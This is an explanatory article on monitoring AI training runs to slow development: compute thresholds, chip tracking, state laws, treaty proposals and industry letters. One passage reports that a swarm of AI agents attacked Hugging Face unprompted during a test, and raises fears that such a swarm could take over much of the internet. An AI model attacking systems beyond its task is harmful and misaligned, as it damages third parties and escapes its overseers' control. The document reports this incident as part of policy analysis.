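# Monitoring large AI training runs to buy time for alignment research

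## What it means to monitor training runs and to buy time

Monitoring large AI training runs is a proposal for governments, rival developers or an independent body to track the specialized chips that companies use to build their most capable AI models, and to check what work those chips perform. Supporters mostly want monitoring as a way to slow AI development, since a company or country that could see its rivals holding back might hold back too. The delay would give researchers more time to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. A small group of specialists worked out the idea from about 2023 onward. In 2026 it reached the heads of the largest AI companies, several of whom now say publicly that the field should move more slowly than it could.

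### What happens in a training run

The models are neural networks, which are long sequences of calculations whose results depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the model is useless until training adjusts them. In pre-training, a program feeds the model text, has it predict each next token (a word or piece of a word), measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the program shifts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Both stages change the weights, so both are part of the training run. Inference comes afterwards, when the developer runs the finished model to produce outputs for customers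 or its own staff without changing the weights.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. For pre-training, a common rule of thumb puts the total at

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights in use for each token and D is the number of tokens. Making a prediction takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the correction takes about four more. Inference needs only the prediction, so it costs roughly 2 × N per token. Take an invented model with 200 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens of training text. Its pre-training comes to about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts commonly use as a unit, gets through perhaps 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in practice, so 10,000 of them would need about 70 days. A thousand-token answer from the finished model takes about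 4 × 10^14 FLOP, or one second of one chip. (Serving customers is less efficient than that, but the contrast survives.)

The contrast holds for a single answer but disappears when all the answers are added up, because a company with hundreds of millions of users produces so many that inference can occupy as much hardware as training, sometimes on the same chips. Reinforcement learning makes the two even harder to tell apart, because the model has to generate attempts before they can be graded, and this uses the same computation as inference. A large, busy data center is therefore not proof of a large training run.

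### Why the chips

Monitoring has to focus on the ingredients of a model, which are data, ideas and chips, because nobody can yet check the model itself well. Present techniques for examining a model's inner workings are too weak to reliably verify a model to an outside party, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists. Chips are physical objects, whereas data and ideas are information that anyone with a copy can duplicate without the first owner noticing.

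The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives five reasons for building verification on AI chips. Frontier models need enormous numbers of them, and the computation used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters are hard to miss because they fill buildings and draw a lot of power (ten thousand H100s use around 7 megawatts before cooling). Suppliers can withhold chips, unlike published ideas. Inspectors can count chips and rate their speed. Very few firms make the chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced ones.

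Everything on that list depends on its least secure assumption, that dangerous models will continue to need a great many chips. Better training methods steadily cut the number of chips that a given capability requires. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also concedes that developers can rent computing capacity in another jurisdiction. The experts it cites disagree sharply about checks built into the hardware. The optimists expect production at scale within two years, for tens of millions of dollars, while the pessimists think that a version good enough for rival states is impossible.

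### Seeing, checking and stopping

Writers on this subject often use "monitoring" for three different jobs. In the narrow sense, monitoring means observing activity, such as through a satellite image of a new data center, an electricity bill or a customs record of a chip shipment. Verification means checking a claim. For example, the operator (the party that owns or runs the chips) declares that a cluster was used throughout March to serve customers, and the verifier (the party that checks compliance) tests that declaration against evidence the operator could not easily fake. Enforcement means acting on the result, such as by withholding chips, fining a company or imposing sanctions on a country.

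One scheme that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes contains all three. A developer would notify its government, or an international body, before training a highly capable model. The company renting out the computing power would check for that notification and refuse access without it. This could work well against a customer who rents, but it would do much less to constrain a developer that owns its data centers or a government that has decided to build a model in secret. Those are the cases that worry rival states.

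### Five steps from monitoring to safety

The argument that monitoring can buy useful time is a chain, and each link can break.

1. Monitoring gives confidence. Each party comes to believe that it would notice if another party trained a forbidden model. This fails if too many chips stay hidden, or if forbidden work looks the same as permitted work.
2. Confidence permits restraint. A party that no longer fears a secret sprint can afford to slow down. This fails if it would rather win than be safe, or if it expects cheats to go unpunished.
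3. Restraint yields time. Dangerous capabilities arrive later than they would have. This fails if progress comes from small experiments and better methods that no limit on large runs touches.
4. Developers spend the time on safety research. This fails if they spend it on products, or on preparing to go faster once the limit ends.
5. The research lowers the risk. This fails if the problem does not yield to a few extra years, or if the important failures appear only in models that the limits forbid anyone to build.

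The probabilities of the steps multiply. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding, all five would hold about a third of the time. That estimate is somewhat too pessimistic, because a leaky limit still causes some delay and a partial result in safety research may still help. But a person can accept every warning about advanced AI and still doubt this remedy because they think one step is unlikely to hold.

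### Where the idea came from

Monitoring training runs is modeled on nuclear arms control. Inspectors cannot read a government's intentions, but they can count missiles and account for uranium, and Washington and Moscow built treaties on that. Chips looked like a promising counterpart to uranium because they were scarce, bulky, very hard to make and indispensable. But the chips that train a dangerous model also run customer-service software, so no treaty could simply keep them out of circulation, and inspectors would have to tell one use from another.

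In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit published a scheme for checking training runs against snapshots of the weights recorded by the chips themselves. The same year, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty with a worldwide cap on training computation, and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked developers to pause their largest experiments, though none of the leading developers did. In 2024 Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and concentrated in few hands. The UN scientists' list closely follows theirs.

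### Plan A

The most detailed proposal of 2026 is *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published in July. Six people wrote it, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen. They call it Plan A because they recommend it rather than predict it. In their scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040.

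Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because so few companies design or manufacture them. They would trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for the data centers, which are too big to hide. Then they would move the chips to licensed sites where each side's auditors can watch the other. The monitoring technology would take a year or two to get ready. China would be signing partly because it fears the same dangers and partly because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

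The authors estimate that the search would find 98.5 percent of existing chips. In a country with chips equal to two million H100s, the missed 1.5 percent would equal 30,000 H100s, enough to repeat the hypothetical training run above in a little over three weeks. So the plan also depends on their estimate that a hidden project of this size would need more than a decade to give its owner a decisive advantage.

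With the chips monitored, both countries together raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts, keep those systems inside guarded data centers, and use them for alignment research. Companies would meanwhile have to open up their research. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that they should disclose "everything but the model weights."

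Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons to limit a delay to decades at most. First, agreements decay. The START and New START treaties on nuclear arms held for decades, but the parties suspended cooperation in 2023 and the last treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Second, chips hidden from inspectors keep working. Third, hardware and methods improve until a university-sized cluster can do what once took a data center the size of a city, and after that inspections can't give anyone confidence that others are complying. Finally, each year without advanced AI prolongs exposure to dangers it might have prevented, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

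A story of this kind is weak evidence that such a deal is attainable. Its American leaders make only good decisions because they were written that way. The Chinese side, at least, has to act on its interests, and much of the work on the story went into that part. Kokotajlo conceded to Axios that the plan's audience is "probably not going to listen."

### The employees' letter

Later in July more than a thousand people who work at the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Pacing means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given capability, and a pause is the extreme case. The signatories warn that their employers may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results, and that no company or country is in a position to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort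 to develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* correctly describes the letter as asking for the ability to slow down while leaving open whether to use it. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), published by CNN, overstates the letter as an appeal to slow down. The letter's wording allowed people who disagree about slowing down to sign it together. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he considered a planned approach better than panic in a crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter. Meta declined to comment to Gold, although its chief AI scientist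 had signed.

The letter is useful, perhaps unintentionally, as testimony about the state of the technology, because people with inside knowledge of the largest training runs wrote that the world lacks the means to control the pace of those runs.

### Amodei's essay and its opponents

Anthropic's chief executive went further on September 12. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that AI had begun to speed up AI development, drastically since the summer. The second was that during a test in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

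Amodei proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. Next, companies in democracies would agree, with government help, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Evaluators can find out things that chip counts and power readings don't show, such as how a company trains its models and what its staff worry about, but only where the company or the law gives them access.

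In 2023, Amodei thought a pause would be pointless because models then were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of strong ones. He argues that current models are informative and that even "an extra year or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, and that Elon Musk said Amodei was right.

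Others disagreed. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI and had said days earlier that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes," according to the Associated Press report *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026). He signed a voluntary accord with six technology executives that month, and his government agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither limits the speed of development. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing to Meta's delay of a model over safety concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). On that view, companies can hold back on their own, without monitors or treaties.

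A second example came on November 30, when Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would set limits on speed. He again called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable." He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence.

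Amodei's own figures suggest a limit to voluntary restraint. In a passage summarized in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he wrote that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A company that waits longer than its lead will be overtaken. Lifland (2026) objects on this ground in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project. He argues that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so an international deal is probably unavoidable. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate from there.

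The lead may be less fixed than that. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that the durable American advantage is having about nine times China's computing power, which a slower research program would leave largely intact. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow American developers closely. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to follow. If these estimates are right, the United States could buy perhaps a year or so by monitoring only its own companies, but the decade in Plan A would still require inspectors in China.

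## Choosing which training runs to monitor

No inspectorate could examine every training run, because students and small companies start them all the time. Nearly all runs are harmless, so a monitoring scheme needs a rule for picking out the few that matter. Almost every law and proposal so far uses a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which its requirements apply to a training run or a cluster of chips.

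The threshold for the size of a training run is a proxy for whether the finished model will be dangerous, which nobody can test before the model exists. A developer can tell a regulator roughly how large a run will be before it begins, because it has to reserve its chips in advance.

### What a threshold can measure

Most thresholds apply to the total FLOP used to make a model. This covers a large run whether the developer finishes it quickly on many chips or slowly on a few. A verifier can't determine the total by inspecting a data center, so it needs records of the whole run. The rule also has to specify which training counts toward the total. California counts pre-training plus any later reinforcement learning or fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples).

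A developer can also start from a model that someone else has already trained. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation of pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A separate limit on post-training FLOP addresses this case by counting only the new computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its limit for a whole run. But fine-tuning a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would typically take less than 10^22 FLOP, well under that limit, and a limit low enough to catch it would also catch many harmless projects. The verifier also has to recognize post-training, which is hard because reinforcement learning and inference share much of the same computation.

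A limit on speed, measured in FLOP per second, applies to a cluster rather than a training run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) treats total FLOP as a proxy for what a model might be able to do, and speed as a measure of a cluster's capacity for large-scale training. A speed limit is the easiest kind to check because inspectors can work out a cluster's speed by counting its chips before any training starts. But it does not distinguish clusters that train models from those that run them for customers, and it misses developers who use a slower cluster for longer or combine several small ones.

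Legislators have also proposed selecting runs by their cost. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, used a training-cost threshold of $100 million. Accountants can audit a cost, but computation keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed sum buys a larger run every year.

### Thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP. Above that total, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties, as *Beyond Training* (2026) explains in a survey of how regulation treats inference. The developer has to evaluate the model's safety and have testers attack it in search of faults, according to Rahman (2026) in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

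Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report any training run above 10^26 FLOP to the US government and to disclose their cybersecurity and risk management practices. The threshold was 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, evidently because the drafters thought the danger of a given amount of computation depended on the field. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

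State laws have since filled part of the gap. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. Covered developers of any size must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law took effect in January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*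 (2026).

An earlier draft of the bill was stricter. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and excluded models below the compute threshold.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its final form in March 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses California's compute and revenue thresholds but gives developers only 72 hours to disclose an incident, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. The version she first signed, in December 2025, also covered some models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a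 larger one or its outputs. The cost threshold for those models was $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026). The amending bill, which the New York State Senate publishes, replaced the original text with one closer to California's law.

Illinois has a similar law. All three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer, defends California's approach in a similar way. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own precautions, checks their claims, and collects evidence for stronger rules later.

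Neither California nor New York requires a developer to get permission before training a model, so a developer that files every document on time may train the largest model it can afford. These laws give someone who wants to buy time information and a legal definition to build on, but they do not halt or delay training runs.

That may change in California. In November 2026 the state government recommended independent testing throughout training, authority to order an emergency shutdown, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. The Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), does not tie the cap to the size of a single run. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, describes it as a limit on the computing power a company may use to have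 AI do AI research. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. These are recommendations to the legislature, which returns on December 7, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue them. In Congress, sponsors have outlined two bills, a revised FRONTIER Act and a SAFE AI Act, but Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, think the states are more likely to act quickly.

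### Proposed limits a thousand times apart

Proposals for international agreements go much further than the laws and differ on where to set the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight of them and found that only four gave any thresholds.

| Proposal | Ban on training runs above | Licensing or monitoring from | Rules for clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above the equivalent of 16 H100s |
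| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP per second, license from 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^20 FLOP per second, license from 10^18 |

The Miotti in the table is Andrea Miotti, the co-author of the 2023 treaty proposal, and Aguirre is the physicist Anthony Aguirre.

Much of the thousandfold difference reflects disagreement over whether the limit should fall below or above today's models. Rahman lists training totals, some of them estimates by the research group Epoch AI: about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, 3.8 × 10^25 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. A ban on runs above 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP would prevent anyone from training a model like these again, while a ban above 10^27 would allow runs up to about fifteen times the size of GPT-5's.

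Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want the training limit set below the frontier because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high could end in human extinction. They also expect training methods to improve before any treaty takes effect, so a run at their limit would by then produce a better model than it would now. People could keep using existing models. The caution makes sense if their estimate of the danger is right. Someone who thinks that today's models are safe and useful, and that the next few will be too, would see the limit as a very large loss.

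The gap is narrower than the bans alone suggest. Miotti and Aguirre would require a license for runs of 10^25 FLOP or more, so an authority could presumably refuse any run between that size and 10^27 FLOP. A great deal would then depend on who ran the licensing office, since a strict one would produce nearly the same result as Al Ramiah's ban, while a lenient one would permit runs a thousand times larger than Scher's limit.

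Miotti's speed limit would itself slow the largest permitted runs, whereas Aguirre's would barely delay them. A cluster running constantly at its full rated speed would take a little over three years to reach the 10^27 FLOP limit at Miotti's ceiling, but less than four months at Aguirre's. Under Scher's rules, 16 H100s at a realistic 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each would take about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach the ban threshold.

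Lower limits are harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that as the limit falls, more people become able to break it, and inspectors have to find smaller facilities. A limit low enough to prevent the danger may therefore be too low to enforce.

### How better methods erode a threshold

Even a well-chosen number goes out of date as training methods improve. If a capability needs C FLOP today and the requirement shrinks by a factor of g each year, then after t years it needs

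C / g^t.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) cites an estimate, from Anson Ho and colleagues and from Epoch AI, that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. The table starts with a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP now. It also includes hypothetical rates of sixfold and sixtyfold a year to show how much the results depend on the assumed rate.

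| Yearly gain | FLOP needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.6 years |
| Sixtyfold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 1.1 years |

At the threefold rate, training a model that just meets California's frontier threshold today would, two years from now, take far less compute than that threshold and only slightly more than Europe's. At the sixfold rate, it would take less than either threshold. At the sixtyfold rate, even the strictest proposal would only monitor the training run, not ban it. The thousandfold gap between the proposed bans equals a little over six years of progress at the slowest rate and under two years at the fastest.

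The true rate is very uncertain. The threefold estimate dates from 2024 or earlier, before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. The rate probably varies by capability. It may also be higher for a company catching up than for one trying something new, because the company catching up can copy known methods or learn from a stronger model's outputs. If AI systems are now speeding up AI research, as Amodei says they are, the current rate could be higher than past rates.

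The erosion of a fixed compute threshold weakens a disclosure law less than a ban. The leading developers use better methods and more chips at the same time, so their newest models should usually stay above the threshold, and dangerous abilities will probably appear in those models first. A disclosure law set at 10^26 FLOP would still draw attention to them. It would miss the larger number of developers who reach the same ability with less compute a year or two later. Missing those developers would make a ban fail, because a ban has to stop them too.

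The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold over time, and Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to have the power to do so quickly. American law changes more slowly. The findings in Senate Bill 53 acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation. From 2028, New York's financial regulator will send state leaders a yearly report that can recommend changes to the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Even at the threefold rate, the computation needed for a given capability falls by two thirds between reports. Scher and colleagues would slow this decline by restricting some AI research, but research is much harder to monitor than chips.

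### Training compute as a proxy for danger

A regulator could adjust for erosion if, at any given time, bigger runs reliably produced more dangerous models. Critics also doubt this, and they have good evidence from training totals. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues count both as near the frontier in late 2025, yet both fall below the European threshold. GPT-4 is well above it, although it is older and weaker on most tests. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship in August 2025, did not reach the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's law.

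Reinforcement learning accounts for some of the mismatch. DeepSeek built R1 from an earlier model, V3, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. By a rough estimate, about a fifth more computation turned an ordinary language model into one that could work through hard problems step by step. California's definition includes this additional computation, but it counts every operation equally, regardless of how much ability it adds.

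Distillation is a problem for similar reasons. A small model can learn much of a large model's ability by training on its outputs, and the small model's own compute total then leaves out most of the computation behind that ability. New York's first definition addressed distillation directly, so its replacement is a loss for anyone who wants to monitor dangerous models even when they are cheap to train.

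Thresholds based on training compute also miss capability gained at inference, where a model often does better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and keeps the best. *Beyond Training* gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can compute for longer when used. The same survey found that all the threshold regimes it examined base their duties on training, and none on inference. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the researcher Hooker calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk."

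Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these facts but reply that a threshold is meant as a first filter, not a verdict on a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that governments can use one to require an audit or risk assessment before a run starts, while leaving low-risk runs alone. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that computation is objective and measurable. They would not use tests of a model's abilities as the main threshold, since no set of tests can cover every risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* accepts thresholds as a standard tool but warns that they focus attention on whatever officials can measure.

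The filter argument is persuasive up to a point. A filter can flag many harmless cases for closer inspection, but it must not miss many dangerous ones, and a high threshold misses models such as DeepSeek-R1. The argument therefore favors a low threshold with light duties, such as giving notice of a run, followed by tests of the model itself. It supports a single high threshold much less, and a ban with no further checks least of all, because everything below the threshold could then proceed.

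### Detecting a run split among cloud providers

A threshold also gives developers a reason to split their work into pieces that each fall below it. Some bank customers similarly break up a large payment to avoid a reporting requirement, a practice investigators call structuring. AI governance researchers had already applied the term to computation, and Seferis and Fist worked out how companies that rent out chips could detect it.

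Seferis and Fist's method begins by sorting customers' jobs. The provider compares each job with limits on its total operations, its speed and the rate at which its machines exchange data. A job counts as training if it exceeds all three limits or if the customer declares it to be training, and as potential training if it exceeds only one or two. Because several small jobs may belong to one large run, the limit on total operations has to be far below the legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24.

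Next, the program adds up each customer's suspicious jobs over every possible stretch of time. It combines jobs that follow one another, jobs that run side by side and exchange a lot of data, and mixtures of the two. If any combination exceeds the legal total, or runs fast enough to reach it within a few years, an inspector examines it more closely.

The reasoning is fairly strong for jobs that run in sequence, since splitting a training run does not change its total computation. It is also strong for disguised jobs, because a customer can add meaningless activity to make training look like something else but cannot remove the computation that training requires. The case is harder to make for jobs that run side by side. These normally have to exchange updates about as large as the model itself after each training step, and Seferis and Fist argue that this traffic would remain conspicuous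 even if better methods cut it a thousandfold. They concede that their approach would fail if the pieces could train almost independently.

The method assumes that fewer than ten providers can host a frontier run, and that these providers know who their customers are, can measure jobs without reading the customer's code or data, and share reports on large jobs with one another or with a central body. It also assumes that developers are in a hurry. Seferis and Fist suppose that nobody wants to spend more than about 18 months on a run, so they count the method as a success if it forces a cheating developer to take three years or more. Providers already collect most of the measurements, but the reporting barely exists. Reporting across borders would need an agreement among governments that don't trust one another.

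Seferis and Fist argue that their method would work, but they did not test it on real or simulated jobs, so nobody knows how often it would raise a false alarm. It would probably do so very often. To stop a 10^26 FLOP run from finishing in three years, the speed limit would have to be about 10^18 FLOP per second, which is roughly what 2,600 H100s deliver in practice. Many companies use that many chips to serve customers. The program would flag them all, and inspectors would need another way to tell which ones were training. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms in order to miss fewer real runs, because they think few companies can afford work on this scale.

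The method also covers only rented chips, so a developer with its own data centers would escape it unless the law required the same reports from owners. The assumption about side-by-side jobs is also weakening. In the experiments that Seferis and Fist considered, the models trained across a few sites had no more than a billion weights. Rahman's simulations suggest that newer methods could split a run that exceeds every current legal threshold across clusters too small for any proposed register, though at a higher cost. He recommends registering clusters by their memory as well as their speed.

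## Counting the chips and finding undeclared data centers

A verifier can enforce a limit on training only for the chips it knows about. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, governments have to track new chips from the factory into facilities that inspectors can visit, and locate the chips that people bought before the agreement began. Owners would declare most of the older chips, so governments would search for the rest. If the tracking works, they only have to do this search once, because nobody can add to a hidden stock afterwards.

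The two researchers think that new chips can be tracked now, and that the search for hidden facilities will fail first as limits get lower. The search has also received less attention. Among the eight proposals they tallied, those by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre set a compute threshold but include no method for finding undeclared facilities.

### From the factory to the data center

Very few companies can make a modern AI chip. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC uses them to produce nearly all of the most advanced processors. Each processor needs high-bandwidth memory to supply data fast enough, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit. Inspectors at a handful of plants could therefore record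 almost every new AI chip before it reached a customer.

Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors follow each chip through testing, packaging and installation. Governments would refuse by default to let chips or chipmaking equipment leave the system, and would close any factory that inspectors could not monitor. If tracking broke down, governments could halt production. A secret factory for frontier chips isn't a realistic worry yet, because such plants are too large and complex to hide. Secret factories would become a realistic worry if much simpler chips were enough to break the rules, but by then small data centers would be an even harder problem.

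The two researchers' judgment covers engineering but not law, commerce or sovereignty. China already makes some of its own AI chips, including Huawei's. A scheme that began at TSMC would miss those unless Beijing also let inspectors into Chinese factories.

Once a chip leaves the factory, a register has to record each change of owner. Seven of the eight proposals include such a register. Under Plan A's version, which Scott Alexander describes in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* on Astral Codex Ten, chip factories, buyers and data centers must register and accept inspections. Buyers also need government permission to resell chips.

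Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes a discrepancy that a register could detect. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. There may be an innocent explanation for the gap of about 50,000, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of those processors went to China. A mandatory register would make this comparison routine instead of leaving it to a supplier and a news agency.

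Chips could also help to prove where they are. In a scheme by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne that Rahman recommends, trusted servers at known places send a chip a challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the servers time the answer. Nothing travels faster than light, so the distance d between a server and the chip must satisfy

d ≤ c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light and t is the time for the round trip. An answer that arrives after 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 600 kilometers. A chip can answer late and seem farther away than it is, but it can't seem nearer. The check depends on the key staying inside the chip, since anyone who copied it could have another device answer instead.

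Most chips now in use can't do this, and manufacturers can add the feature later only if the chips already have the right firmware. That gap will last as long as today's chips remain useful. A chip that stops answering may be hidden, broken or switched off, so one silent chip would mean very little. Tens of thousands going silent together would justify an investigation.

### Chips already sold or smuggled

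For the existing stock, Koopmanschap and Barten rely on data from Epoch AI. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown parties. Only 15 percent of the total, about 3 million, sit in facilities that Epoch AI has identified. (The unit may really be H100-equivalents, because the total is close to what Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply for the world stock in that unit.)

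The 15 percent understates how much could be found, because Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for the largest sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier effort of the same kind, listed more than 500 systems but covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of world capacity. Governments could do much better by asking the owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and each knows where its data centers are. A reporting law that covered those five companies would account for about 14 million of the 20.2 million.

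Most frontier developers don't own the hardware they train on, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out, so a chip register needs to name the user of the chips as well as the owner.

Chips without a known owner are a more serious problem, and estimates of smuggling give some idea of its size. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China in violation of US export controls by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's.

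Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scales the total up to account for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the volume each handles. The central estimates, 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close, but the first depends heavily on a guess that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggled chips, and Epoch AI considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. The second borrows much of its method from the think tank CNAS (2025), which had estimated the 2024 total at around 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

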